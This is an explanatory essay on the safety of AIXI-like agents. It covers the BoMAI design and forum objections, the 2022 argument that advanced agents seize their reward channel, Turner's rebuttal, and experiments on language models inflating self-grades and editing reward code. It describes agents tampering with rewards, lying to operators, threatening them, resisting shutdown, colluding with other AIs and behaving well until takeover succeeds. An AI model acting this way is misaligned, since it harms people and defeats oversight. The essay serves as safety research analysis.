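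An agent that explored unknown environments by itself would sooner or later try something irreversible. BoMAI therefore lets a human mentor, who is not the operator, choose the actions in some episodes. It has a prior over the policies the mentor might follow, and it calculates how much it expects a mentor-led episode to change its beliefs about the world and the mentor. This quantity is the expected information gain, IG. BoMAI hands over episode i with probability

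pᵢ = min(1, η · IGᵢ)

where η is a positive constant. The theorems about BoMAI's competence assume that the true environment μ and the mentor's true policy π are among its hypotheses. This makes the agent hopelessly slow, since some of its models have to simulate the entire world.

The first theorem limits how often it needs the mentor:

E[Σ pᵢ²] ≤ η · Ent(w) / (w(π) · w(μ))

Here w(π) and w(μ) are the prior weights of the true policy and the true environment, and Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, which measures BoMAI's initial uncertainty. The expected information from episode i is at least pᵢ · IGᵢ, which is at least pᵢ²/η. Because BoMAI's initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the sum is bounded. For example, pᵢ = 1/i satisfies a bound of this kind. The mentor would then lead about seven of the first 1,000 episodes and about seven of the next 999,000.

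Two further theorems cover BoMAI's forecasts. With probability 1, the probabilities that its chosen model gives to the possible courses of an episode converge to the true ones, both for its own policy and for the mentor's. It follows that BoMAI eventually does at least as well as the mentor:

lim inf (V_BoMAI − V_mentor) ≥ 0 with probability 1

where V is the true expected reward in an episode. Suppose the model's estimate of each policy's reward is within 0.01 of the truth. BoMAI follows the plan that the model rates highest, so the plan can be at most 0.02 worse than the mentor's policy.

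A mentor can thus correct a dogmatic prior, for example by cleaning for one evening in place of the robot that stays in its dock. If the mentor never cleans either, the theorem doesn't help. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than any human, because it draws the best possible conclusions from what it observes, but they prove only that it reaches the mentor's level.

### Two models with the same forecasts

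The sealed room prevents outside events from affecting the current episode's rewards. But BoMAI has to learn this, and its data may also fit a model in which outside events do affect those rewards.

One model simulates the room until the operator types a reward, and outputs the number typed. Another keeps simulating the world for a year and outputs the number then stored in the computer's memory. The rewards are ambiguous, as the cleaning robot's were, because the two models make identical forecasts as long as nobody tampers with the memory. But if BoMAI plans with the second model, it has a reason to get the operator to build an agent outside the room that will break in within the year and change the stored rewards to 1.

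Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the reward it predicts does not depend on events outside the room that the episode's actions affect. The keyboard model is benign, but the memory-reading model is not. The data may never distinguish the two, so the prior has to favour the benign one. The memory-reading model should need more working memory, because it must keep track of events outside the room before it can output a reward, and the factor β^ℓ penalises the extra memory.

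Suppose the memory-reading model needs 20 more cells than the keyboard model, but the rest of the prior gives it 1,024 times as much weight, perhaps because its machine has a shorter description.

| β | Penalty for 20 extra cells | Odds for the memory-reading model | BoMAI plans with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 125 to 1 | Memory-reading model |
| 0.7 | 0.0008 | 0.8 to 1 | Keyboard model |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.001 to 1 | Keyboard model |

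Both models predict every observation equally well, so the odds between them stay the same however many episodes pass. BoMAI is safe when β is 0.7 and unsafe when β is 0.9.

A smaller β also lowers the weight of the true environment, which appears in the denominator of the bound on exploration. If the true environment needs 1,000 cells, lowering β from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the bound by a factor of more than 10²⁵⁰. BoMAI may then depend on its mentor for a very long time.

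The safety theorem says that for every δ above zero, a small enough β ensures that

P(from some episode on, BoMAI plans only with benign models) ≥ 1 − δ

It depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, under which a sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the best model of the keyboard kind. To show that the assumption is testable, Cohen and colleagues compared ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the agents with above-median scores. The widest layer of that network had 20 units for a task described by two numbers, 24 units for one described by four numbers, and 400 and 1,600 units for two tasks described by 24 numbers.

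The trend fits the assumption, but the networks belong to agents trained to choose actions, and the width of a layer is only a rough measure of memory. Cohen and colleagues say that this does not settle whether the assumption holds. They suggest comparing pairs of environments in which one contains the other, since the proof requires only this case.

### Prizes for objections

Michael Cohen had first posted the design on the AI Alignment Forum early in 2019 and offered prizes for comments. His post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), lists eight winning comments, with prizes totaling $365. Wei Dai and Christiano wrote six of them.

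Christiano showed in a comment that the original prior would behave very strangely. It penalized a model for its running time and for the length of the shortest program that prints the model's description, but not for the time this program takes. Christiano supposed that simulating the room takes at least 10¹⁵ steps per episode and that β is below 0.999. The honest model's running-time penalty is then more than 10¹² bits. A rival program could work out the answers for the first N episodes in advance and print a model that only looks them up in a table. This would add only a few bits, plus the bits needed to specify N. The running-time penalty would start to matter only once N exceeded every number that a program of about 10¹² bits can print.

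Cohen conceded the point. The revised version of May 2019 penalized each model for the number of internal states in its own Turing machine, so that a long table would lower a model's prior.

That version still penalized running time, by β^ℓ for ℓ computation steps per episode. It also added an antechamber, meant to slow the memory-reading model. With some probability p, the operator had to take a drug there that erased all memory of the episode. The memory-reading model had to simulate what happened outside before it had information on whether the operator took the drug, so it had to assume one case. If the assumption was wrong, it had to go back and simulate the other.

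Under the Useless Computation Assumption, each wrong guess wastes at least a fixed number of steps, c₁ if the operator forgets and c₂ if not. However the model guesses, its average waste per episode is at least the smaller of c₁ · p and c₂ · (1 − p). If p is one half and either mistake wastes 100 steps, the model wastes an average of 50 steps per episode. With β at 0.9, this reduces the model's weight by a factor of about 190, which cancels a head start of seven bits.

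David Krueger won a prize for questioning whether the computation spent simulating the future would be wasted. Operators think about what they will do after the episode, so a model already has to simulate those thoughts to predict what they type. The memory-reading model could reuse some of that computation when it simulates the future. Cohen replied that the overlap would be incomplete, because operators do not imagine everything in the outside world that affects later episodes.

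The May version needed two more assumptions. The first was that the prior gives more weight to a model that applies one rule to all actions than to one that applies different rules to the actions BoMAI takes and those it never takes. The second was that a short English sentence can describe an accurate model only as a simulation of some feature of the real world. The 2020 version penalized models for memory instead of time, and no longer needed the drug or the assumption about useless computation.

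### Speed priors as a defence against simulators

The idea of charging for computation is older than BoMAI. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, trace it to Leonid Levin's work on programs that are both short and fast. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the speed prior in 2002, and Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, improved it. A simple version gives a program of length ℓ that runs for t steps a weight of

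2^(−ℓ) / t

Such a prior gives every infinite sequence a probability of zero, because the computation time t grows without limit, but it still predicts well. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates a sequence and takes n² steps to print n bits. After a million bits, the program's weight is about 2^(−1,040), so the probabilities given to wrong bits add up to at most 721, compared with at most 693 for the universal prior.

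BoMAI could not use this prior. According to Cohen's post, the good results hold for an agent that averages over all hypotheses and for one that picks the best hypothesis from a prior that gives the truth some weight, but they appear to fail for an agent that picks one hypothesis from a speed prior. BoMAI's prior therefore penalizes each model for the resources it may use per episode, and this penalty applies only once, however many episodes follow.

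Speed priors might also weaken the malign prior argument, because simulated universes take so long to run. Whether this helps depends on how steep the charge is. Suppose three programs predict the operator equally well:

- A direct predictor has a million bits of rules about human behaviour and runs for 10⁸ steps.
- A reasoner with aims of its own has 100,000 bits, works out the rules for itself and runs for 5 × 10⁸ steps.
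- A simulated universe has 200 bits of laws and starting conditions. It takes 10²⁴⁶ steps, one for each Planck volume of a universe like ours at each Planck time.

The table gives each program's cost in bits, including the charge for running time.

| Charge for t steps | Direct predictor | Reasoner | Simulated universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight divided by t | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Weight times 0.999^t | 1,140,000 | 820,000 | About 10²⁴³ |
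| Weight times 0.99^t | 2,450,000 | 7,350,000 | About 10²⁴⁴ |

Dividing by the running time hardly affects the simulated universe, because 10²⁴⁶ steps add a penalty of only about 817 bits. Either of the steeper penalties rules it out, and so would a penalty for memory, since the program must store the state of its universe. But at 0.999 the reasoner comes out ahead, and it could predict honestly until it had a chance to manipulate someone. The direct predictor comes out ahead only at 0.99. The lengths and running times of the first two programs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

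Dai raised this kind of objection and won the largest prize, $120. He pointed out that an exact simulation of quantum physics takes exponentially many steps on an ordinary computer, so the true model of the room would start with almost no weight. The leading model might instead be an alien superintelligence that invents fast approximations. He compared this to a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general problem-solver, because a list of solutions to every problem on the way would be much longer.

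Christiano added that the laws of physics may take far fewer bits to specify than a good approximation of them. A direct program has to contain the approximation, but scientists who know the laws can derive it.

Cohen replied that a program in which aliens run a prediction algorithm must be slower than the algorithm alone, and was 97% confident that it would take at least twice as long. Cohen also argued that a program that does science in order to predict is shorter than one that does science and later betrays its user. Dai answered that a reasoner could have the most heavily used parts of the algorithm built in, which would avoid most of the slowdown. Christiano thought the case for speed priors was good only if the prior counted running time and ignored program length, because such a prior would exclude all programs that reason.

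They also disagreed about how much it helps to use a single model. Cohen thought that simulators with a fiftieth of the total weight could take over an agent that averages its hypotheses, whereas BoMAI uses only the model with the most weight. Christiano saw little benefit, because he expected that model itself to contain such simulators.

If β is extremely small, the leading model just copies random bits, which is harmless but useless. Cohen suggested starting there and raising the allowed computation gradually. Dai objected that nobody knows whether a safe and useful range exists or how wide it is, and that finding its upper end by trial and error would be dangerous.

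### Before the guarantee takes effect

The safety theorem guarantees that BoMAI will eventually plan only with benign models, but doesn't specify when. Christiano noted that the theorem is compatible with simulators causing trouble any finite number of times. Each time they cause BoMAI to do something that turns out differently from their forecast, their model loses weight, so they must eventually stop. This assumes people are still there to run the next episode. Dai asked for a bound on the number of episodes before BoMAI becomes safe, and noted that the guarantee may be of only academic interest if a single bad episode can cause a disaster.

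Christiano also argued that the theorem did not need to treat memory-reading models specially. Such a model can make BoMAI tamper with the stored rewards only by forecasting a result that the keyboard model does not. If the keyboard model is right, the forecast will fail, and this can happen only finitely many times. Cohen agreed that trial and error would lead to the same limit, but wanted a proof in which BoMAI rejects the dangerous model without first acting on it. Christiano replied that other hazards resemble the memory problem and that the theorem avoids them only because it concerns the limit.

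Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. Because it never observes the outside world directly, it should learn this long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans involving that world. The argument is plausible for an agent whose knowledge grows slowly from experience, but weaker if the leading model already contains a capable reasoner, which could know a great deal about the outside world from the start.

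### Persuasion inside the room

BoMAI can still manipulate the operator even if its model is benign. Cohen originally called the agent itself benign. Dai objected that it would still take over the operator's mind if this brought the maximum reward, and Cohen changed "benign" in the title to "unambitious".

In one of Dai's examples, an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, saying so would make the operator leave and BoMAI would receive 0 reward for the rest of the episode, so it answers no. Dai suggested letting the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode, which would remove the incentive to keep the operator in the room.

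Other answers could do harm after the operator leaves. BoMAI might persuade the operator of a world view that justifies generous rewards, and the operator might then spread it. BoMAI would not be aiming to spread the view, but it would have no incentive to avoid doing so. Cohen thought such a catastrophe was unlikely unless an agent was trying to cause it, and proposed adding a second person who could stop the episode at the first sign of manipulation.

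BoMAI could also threaten the operator with damage outside the sealed room unless it received high rewards. Cohen and colleagues answer that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing there.

Christiano was concerned that BoMAI learns to give answers that look good to a human but may not be good. People who relied on it could fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against an earlier proposal, so that the operators become better judges. Dai pointed out that this second answer is also optimised to persuade, so the operators would need a third episode to check it, and so on through a rapidly growing tree of arguments.

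## 2022: the argument that advanced agents intervene in their own reward

BoMAI could plan with a keyboard model or a memory-reading model of its reward, and its data might never show which was right. In 2022 Cohen, Hutter and the Oxford researcher Michael Osborne argued in AI Magazine that almost any advanced agent that maximises reward faces the same ambiguity. Their paper, "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward", predicts that such an agent would run experiments to find out which model was right and then try to take lasting control of its reward channel. Ring and Orseau had assumed in 2011 that their agents would explore enough to discover the delusion box, and the 2022 paper gives reasons to expect that exploration.

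### The box and the camera

The argument starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number is always right, so the designers do not have to judge the state of the world themselves. They point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits from the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect the number, because nobody can give it a program for the real world.

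The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses the obvious alternative of telling the agent in words to make the world better. Cohen replies that a reinforcement learner has actions and observations, and that nobody has shown where such a sentence would enter the calculation that selects the actions. He does not think it impossible, but had seen no convincing proposal. Language models have since become good at following written instructions, but they learned to do so through training that partly uses rewards.

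Two hypotheses about the reward fit everything the agent has seen. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. ("Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" close to it.) Other proximal hypotheses are possible, such as that the reward equals the number that travels down the wire after the program has read the digits.

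| Situation | Distal prediction | Proximal prediction | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box shows 0.58, clear view | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Box shows 0.61, clear view | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Box shows 0.60, paper with a 1 in front of the camera | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |

Until something comes between the box and the camera, the agent can collect data for years without learning which hypothesis is right.

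### One test, in numbers

Suppose the shortest program for the distal hypothesis has 1,000 bits and the shortest for the proximal one has 1,010. The distal program then starts with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the proximal one. After a thousand ordinary readings the odds are still 1,024 to 1, because both programs predicted every reading.

Now the agent holds up the sheet of paper and receives a reward of 1. If the programs are deterministic, this result eliminates the distal program. If the distal program instead gives this result a one-in-a-million chance, the odds shift by a factor of a million, to about 977 to 1 in favour of the proximal hypothesis. A second test with the same result raises them to nearly a billion to one.

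The agent first has to decide whether the test is worth running. Suppose it loses 0.6 of reward by running the test, the ordinary amount for one step. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent can then get 1 per step by leaving the paper in place, a gain of 0.4 per step. If it gives that hypothesis a probability of p, the test increases its expected total reward when more than 0.6/(0.4p), or 1.5/p, steps remain afterwards.

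| Extra length of the proximal program | Its prior probability | Steps needed for the test to pay | Time at one reading per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 in 2 | 3 | 3 seconds |
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,025 | About 1,540 | 26 minutes |
| 20 bits | About 1 in a million | 1.6 million | 18 days |
| 30 bits | About 1 in a billion | 1.6 billion | 51 years |
| 40 bits | About 1 in a trillion | 1.6 trillion | 52,000 years |

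Each extra bit roughly doubles the horizon at which curiosity is worthwhile for the agent. The calculation doesn't account for people, who would take the paper away. An agent that expected this would need a better plan before it could benefit from the answer.

### Six assumptions

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne state the argument as numbered assumptions so that a critic can say exactly where it fails. Cohen encourages researchers to design agents that violate at least one of these assumptions.

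| | Assumption | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do | Narrow tasks, in which fixed habits are enough |
| 2 | It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents designed to plan differently, for example by assuming the worst |
| 3 | It does not start out vastly more confident in the distal hypothesis than in the proximal one | A chess program |
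| 4 | Testing the two hypotheses costs little | Agents that count only the next few rewards |
| 5 | An agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably gain lasting control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, like BoMAI |
| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent at any game that it is possible to win | Agents only slightly more capable than people |

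Cohen supports the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 rounds of each. To score well, it has to use the first few rounds to guess what earns points and test its guesses, then apply what it learned in the remaining rounds. Many valuable jobs also require someone to work out along the way what counts as success. Knowledge from earlier games helps, since a shiny yellow disc is probably a coin, but the agent still has to test its guesses.

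The second assumption seems likely to hold by default, because agents that understand the value of information earn more reward. Engineers might program agents to plan with this in mind, or agents might learn to do so in training. Cohen lists the assumption separately because he has designed an agent that violates it, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

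Most of the dispute about the argument is about the third assumption, and whether it holds depends on the task. For a chess program, "winning brings reward" is a very short hypothesis. The proximal alternative has to describe a planet and a computer on it that scores a simulated game, so it may be hundreds of bits longer, and no realistic horizon would justify a test. It is also hard to imagine which pawn moves would test this. But an agent that works with cameras, computers and people has to model them anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little length. It might even be shorter, because a program that predicts what the camera sees must already locate the camera, and would have to locate the box as well to take the reward from it.

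One of the podcast's hosts proposed holding up paper a few times during training and signalling to the agent that these readings do not count. Cohen imagined the signal as a button meaning "this is not your real reward", and answered that the proximal hypothesis could be revised so that the reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. This version fits the new data but takes more bits. Cohen thought such tricks might make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignores it, and wanted people to study them. If the tricks added 30 bits to the 10-bit difference in the example, the necessary horizon would grow from 26 minutes to 52,000 years.

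The argument for the fourth assumption is that a brilliant experimenter can usually find an experiment that sacrifices little reward. A chess program has about 20 moves to choose from, but an agent in the real world has countless actions, including easy ones like holding up a sheet of paper.

The argument needs its last two assumptions to get from a forged reward to a catastrophe, and they are the hardest to test. A host remarked that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it is very hard, but argued that an agent far more capable than people would find a way if one existed, and would overcome human efforts to stop it.

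### From a sheet of paper to lasting control

Once the test has ruled out the distal hypothesis, the agent tries to maximise the number its camera records. Placing a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera works only until the operators notice, so an agent that plans far ahead will wait until it can also prevent anyone from interfering.

The hosts suggested that the agent would do something easier, such as making the memory cell that stores its reward always read 1. Cohen replied that people could still shut the computer down the next day, so the agent would have to secure it too. He said the agent would not edit its own code to make itself believe the distal hypothesis, because, given its current beliefs, it would expect less reward from doing so. Once assured of the maximum reward, it would also avoid experimenting on its own hardware, for much the same reason that people do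 not operate on their own brains.

The agent would then never stop trying to make its control more secure. Cohen's example is an agent that can raise its chance of receiving the maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. The increase adds about eleven months of expected reward, so the agent would sacrifice a lot for it. In a short account of the paper republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the threats to the camera. More energy can always reduce such risks a little further, so the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, including the energy they need to grow food.

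Cohen doubts that a milder version of the argument applies to weaker agents. An agent that cannot take over the world gets shut down if it does anything that looks bad, so tampering would lower its expected reward. The theory therefore predicts that such agents will behave well, which makes it hard to refute by watching them.

Other AI systems might try to stop the agent. Cohen thinks they would give in if they also maximised long-term reward, because the strongest agent could offer to secure the maximum reward for all of them in exchange for their silence. Two equally strong agents could share the work of defending their reward channels, since one asteroid defence would protect both. Cohen argues that rewarding one agent for thwarting the other would be unstable, because any slip would give one agent the advantage. For instance, if both could act only by showing text to people, the one that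 lost people's trust would lose nearly all its influence.

This argument applies to overseers that satisfy the first four assumptions and believe the offer. An overseer that counts only its reward for the next hour has little to gain from a promise about the next million years. The overseers would also need some assurance that an agent that wants all available energy would keep using part of it for them.

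### Goals learned from human actions

The paper extends the argument to assistance games, in which a person and an AI share a goal that only the person knows at first. The AI receives no reward. It watches what the person does, infers the goal by inverse reinforcement learning and then helps achieve it.

But the AI has to observe the person's actions through some machine, so the same ambiguity returns. For example, a camera might record someone who cooks supper every evening. The distal hypothesis is that the person cooks so that the family can eat, and the proximal hypothesis is that the person cooks so that recordings of cooking enter the AI's computer. Both hypotheses explain every recording. An AI that adopted the proximal one would take over the computer and keep entering recordings of cooking, whether or not the family ate.

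Cohen concedes that an agent is somewhat more likely to dismiss the proximal hypothesis from the start here than in the case of rewards. But simplicity may not be enough to exclude it, because it resembles the degenerate explanation that a café customer values ordering whatever they order. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that explanations of this type are nearly as short as the shortest one that fits.

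Cohen says that the agent would again have an incentive to test the hypotheses, though with a different test. The result seems less certain than in the case of the box, where the agent's program counts whatever number arrives as reward, so the proximal hypothesis is bound to win. If the AI disconnected the recorder and watched through a second camera, the person would presumably keep cooking, which would be evidence for the distal hypothesis. The extension therefore depends on how the AI's program treats its data. If the program defines "the person's actions" as whatever the recorder contains, forged recordings count as actions and the original problem returns.

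### Whether trained systems pursue reward

AIXI maximises reward by definition, but today's systems are trained neural networks. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (July 2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that these networks will not generally adopt reward as their goal. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat a pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward over the pizza.

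A note that Turner added in 2023 limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods. These methods run the network, score its output, and adjust its connections to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score acts on the network from outside, and the network need not represent it. A cleaning robot trained this way might acquire a habit of removing dirt, and keep removing dirt when someone offers it the supervisor's keyboard. Turner agrees that AIXI would maximise reward, but considers its method a poor use of computing power.

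Turner had also argued that a network has not yet learned about rewards early in training, when its goals form, so it could hardly come to value them. Turner no longer relies on this argument, since language models learn what rewards are from text before reinforcement learning begins. This later training could therefore strengthen any reward-seeking thoughts they already have. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously from reinforcement learning.

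Cohen gave two replies in the Hear This Idea interview. The first is that a system cannot become far better than any person at obtaining reward without trying to obtain it. The second avoids the word "reward". An agent facing new tasks needs some observations that inform it about its goal, such as a game's score or a user saying "perfect, that's great". These observations arrive through physical equipment, so a capable agent can interfere with them. For example, a chatbot that had learned to seek praise could tamper with the microphone that picks up the praise.

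Cohen describes a program that "just wants to win at chess" as one that firmly believes reward comes from winning. He prefers to call this a belief because that shows how strong a bias the designers would have to build in. Treating the goal as a belief works for chess, but it makes the 2022 conclusion depend heavily on the third assumption. Turner's claim is, in effect, that training often supplies that bias, and the paper cannot rule this out for a network whose internal goals nobody can read.

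Goal misgeneralisation offers some evidence for Turner's view. In one example, an agent learns a video game in which the star it must reach is always on the right. When the designers move the star, the agent still runs to the right. Cohen expects a more advanced agent to try one interpretation, see whether it earns reward, and switch if it doesn't. This only works if the agent still receives rewards after training, which may not happen in such experiments. Cohen adds that agents without this feedback will be of limited use for some purposes.

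Human evolution seems to be another counterexample, because natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen's explanation is that evolution is slow and relies on real lives. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for selection to have adapted people to them. A learning algorithm with a good model of the world could train an agent on imagined situations, including ones that have never occurred, and correct such failures much sooner.

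Wyeth addressed Turner's objection in the discussion of *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*. Wyeth wrote that today's systems do not receive rewards the whole time they are in use, but that companies want them to do longer tasks and keep learning as they work. Rewards might then change a system's connections many times during a single task. The system could probably tell from these changes how well it was doing, and developers might also show it the rewards directly.

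Wyeth described three ways in which such a system could still come to pursue something else:

- The rewards might work differently once training ends, so that whatever the system was optimising no longer makes sense.
- The system might become capable enough to reflect on its place in the world and stop caring about reward.
- It might have pursued a substitute for reward all along, until some change in circumstances, such as a new year or a new president, separates the two.

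Conversations with Cohen made Wyeth less worried about the second possibility, and especially about the third. Wyeth asks why a change of date should disrupt a system's goal but not its abilities, if the system generalises well and training has rewarded it across a very wide range of tasks. In the same discussion, Cohen wrote that the idea of inner misalignment, in which a system's goal differs from the one its training rewards, originated within the AIXI framework. Cohen thinks it is unlikely to be a problem for highly advanced agents.

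One answer to Wyeth's question is that a system that loses its abilities does worse at almost any goal, so training on varied tasks corrects such failures whatever the system is pursuing. But training does not favour either of two goals that have always led to the same actions, because both receive the same rewards. Wyeth acknowledges the remaining uncertainty and notes that both outcomes are dangerous by default, because an advanced system that pursues reward may seize its reward channel, and one that pursues something else may have no better reason to spare people.

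### Tests on language models

Africa and Ting's experiment, in which language models graded their own answers, bears directly on this dispute. They trained each model for 500 rounds on 100 repeating examples, using REINFORCE, one of the algorithms Turner's claim covers. In each round the model wrote an answer and then a grade, and the algorithm adjusted how it produced both in response to the reward. The prompts were the same whether or not the grade affected the reward, so any additional grade inflation when it did came from that link.

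When the grades Llama gave itself determined its reward, it inflated them and mostly abandoned the tasks. Mistral also inflated its grades, but still answered 75% of the arithmetic problems correctly. Africa and Ting infer that a capable model may treat honest work and inflated grades as two sources of reward that can be added together.

The results show that a model can learn to exploit its reward channel, but not why. REINFORCE makes high grades more frequent because they were rewarded, which could produce either a desire for reward or a mere habit of writing high numbers. The results fit both explanations because the highest grade always brought the highest reward during training. One could distinguish them by telling a trained model that low grades now bring more reward and recording its first answer, before further training changes it. Only a model that desired reward would lower its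 grade. The models also only had to write a number, which takes far less ingenuity than reaching a protected reward channel.

In an earlier experiment, published in 2024, Anthropic gave models an opportunity closer to a delusion box. The researchers first trained versions of Claude on tasks that rewarded progressively worse forms of gaming, then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. The models altered that code in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this in favour of the 2022 claim. The result shows that training on gaming rarely led to tampering, but the 2022 paper concerns agents capable enough to keep control of the channel afterwards, which these models were not.

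Many reports of "reward hacking" are weaker evidence than the name suggests. A model asked to write a function might insert the answers that the automatic tests expect. This passes the tests in an unintended way but leaves the scoring program unchanged, and the model may not be pursuing the score itself. Turner calls this specification gaming. He has since proposed a test for whether a system is a reward optimizer. The system must choose more reward rather than a completed task in over 70% of cases, across varied tasks, and must try to influence the reward signal itself. The tendency must also come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that encourage it.

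### AIXI Labs and reward as a signal

AIXI Labs, a new research group, was announced on 22 July 2026, according to Wyeth's list of posts. The core team of the London non-profit is Wyeth, its founder and director; Hutter, its research director; and Aram Ebtekar, its founding research scientist. In May, Wyeth had argued in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (2026) that all approaches to alignment face the same obstacle. AIXI Labs describes the central problem as teaching an agent to act competently on people's behalf without letting it corrupt the teaching.

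The group is motivated by the belief that agents that learn continually and plan far ahead become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful. It acknowledges that this claim needs a more rigorous basis, and that it does not know how such agents would converge on AIXI or how closely. A commenter on the announcement accepted that one could define a series of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but saw little reason to believe that the usual training methods produce such a series.

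The commenter's main objection is that a reward is a signal designers use to try to elicit some behaviour. For example, a cleaning robot's supervisor types 1 to convey that the floor should be clean. A learner that understood this would ignore a 1 it had typed itself, but AIXI values every 1 equally. In the commenter's view, the magic box therefore removes the wrong difficulty. It ensures that the designers know how good the world is, but the agent was never trying to understand what they meant. It is then unsurprising that such agents seize their reward channels, since the problem they solve never required the reward to communicate anything.

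The commenter considers assistance games a better model, but was not persuaded by the paper's treatment of them. That treatment combines an idealised, extremely powerful learner with a very crude account of how people communicate. It also ranks hypotheses about the person's goal by a rough analogy with AIXI, although AIXI was not designed to solve assistance games. People also know that their own observations pass through eyes and nerves, yet they still learn what others want.

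This is a strong objection to treating the 2022 result as a forecast for every kind of learner. It helps designers less in building a safe one, because they would still have to specify what counts as a genuine message and what it is evidence for. The same problem arose with the drone that could text itself from its owner's phone. Everitt and Hutter's agent treated rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function, and still needed a constraint to stop it from choosing its own evidence. Cohen's question about where a written instruction enters the agent's program also applies here.

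The commenter also argues that current practice already handles the signalling problem fairly well. Developers train a model on a large body of text, which may make its later behaviour easier to predict. They then reward it through a fairly secure channel, in separate episodes that are relatively easy to judge. The commenter expects them to broaden training only if their signals keep working. In comments from March, however, Wyeth describes pressure towards long tasks and learning during deployment. If the 2022 argument is right, commercial success would be poor evidence that the signals worked, because an agent planning to take control of its reward would also behave well until it could succeed.

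AIXI Labs expects its research to make the dangers of superintelligence clearer to scientists. It hopes to build a theory of learning that explains current systems, accounts for the risk of losing control of them, and makes surprising predictions that experiments confirm. According to its job advertisement, AIXI Labs plans to test whether language-model agents become deceptive or seek power under realistic conditions, as the theory predicts. It will also build and test safeguards based on Cohen's cautious variants of AIXI.

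One participant in the discussion worried that discoveries about AIXI could help someone build a capable agent that cares only about reward. Someone replied on the group's behalf that they would not advocate training language models to be more like AIXI and would, if anything, argue against it.

The group has promised to publish results that contradict its expectations, but its announcement does not specify what would count against convergence to AIXI. The commenter suggested an experiment in which researchers would build a series of agents with longer and longer horizons, each better than the last at working out what people want. The researchers would look for a point at which the agents begin to ignore what the signals mean and pursue the signals themselves. If the agents kept improving without reaching that point, the case for convergence would be weaker.

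## Up to 2026: pessimistic agents, human mentors and predictors without rewards

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that violates one of the 2022 argument's assumptions. The agent learns like AIXI but plans for the worst of the likely worlds instead of averaging over all of them.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

To choose an action, the agent ranks its world models, which can include all of AIXI's, by their current weight. It takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers set. If M(β) is this set of models, the agent follows the policy

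arg max over π of min over ν in M(β) of V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in model ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the cleaning robot has two models left. In the first, μ, the reward is whatever someone types on the supervisor's keyboard. The second makes the same predictions until the robot first seizes the keyboard, then predicts a reward of 0 forever. This extra rule takes 3 bits, so the second model has an eighth of the first one's weight.

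| Plan | Value under μ (weight 8/9) | Value under the second model (weight 1/9) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Seize the keyboard | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |

AIXI acts on the average and seizes the keyboard. If β is 0.95, μ alone does not have enough weight to fill the set, so the pessimistic agent also considers the second model and keeps cleaning. If β is 0.8, it considers only μ and seizes the keyboard.

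As long as the robot leaves the keyboard alone, nothing refutes the second model. A dogmatic prior also relies on an unrefuted threat, but here the threat prevents harm. Designers do not have to write the second model themselves, because a rich enough set of models contains, alongside the true model, one like it for every event that a program can recognise within certain limits of time and memory. One such event is covering the camera with a sheet of paper, which is the test an advanced agent would run according to the 2022 argument.

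The companion protects people only while it belongs to M(β), which it does as long as its weight exceeds 1 − β. Before the event, its weight is always c times that of the true model, where c is the ratio of their prior weights. The true model can lose weight through bad luck, but the chance that its weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%, and the same rule holds for other fractions. It follows that, with a probability of at least

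1 − (1 − β) / (c · w(μ))

the agent never causes the event for the first time. Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true model. Either the mentor causes the event first or it never happens.

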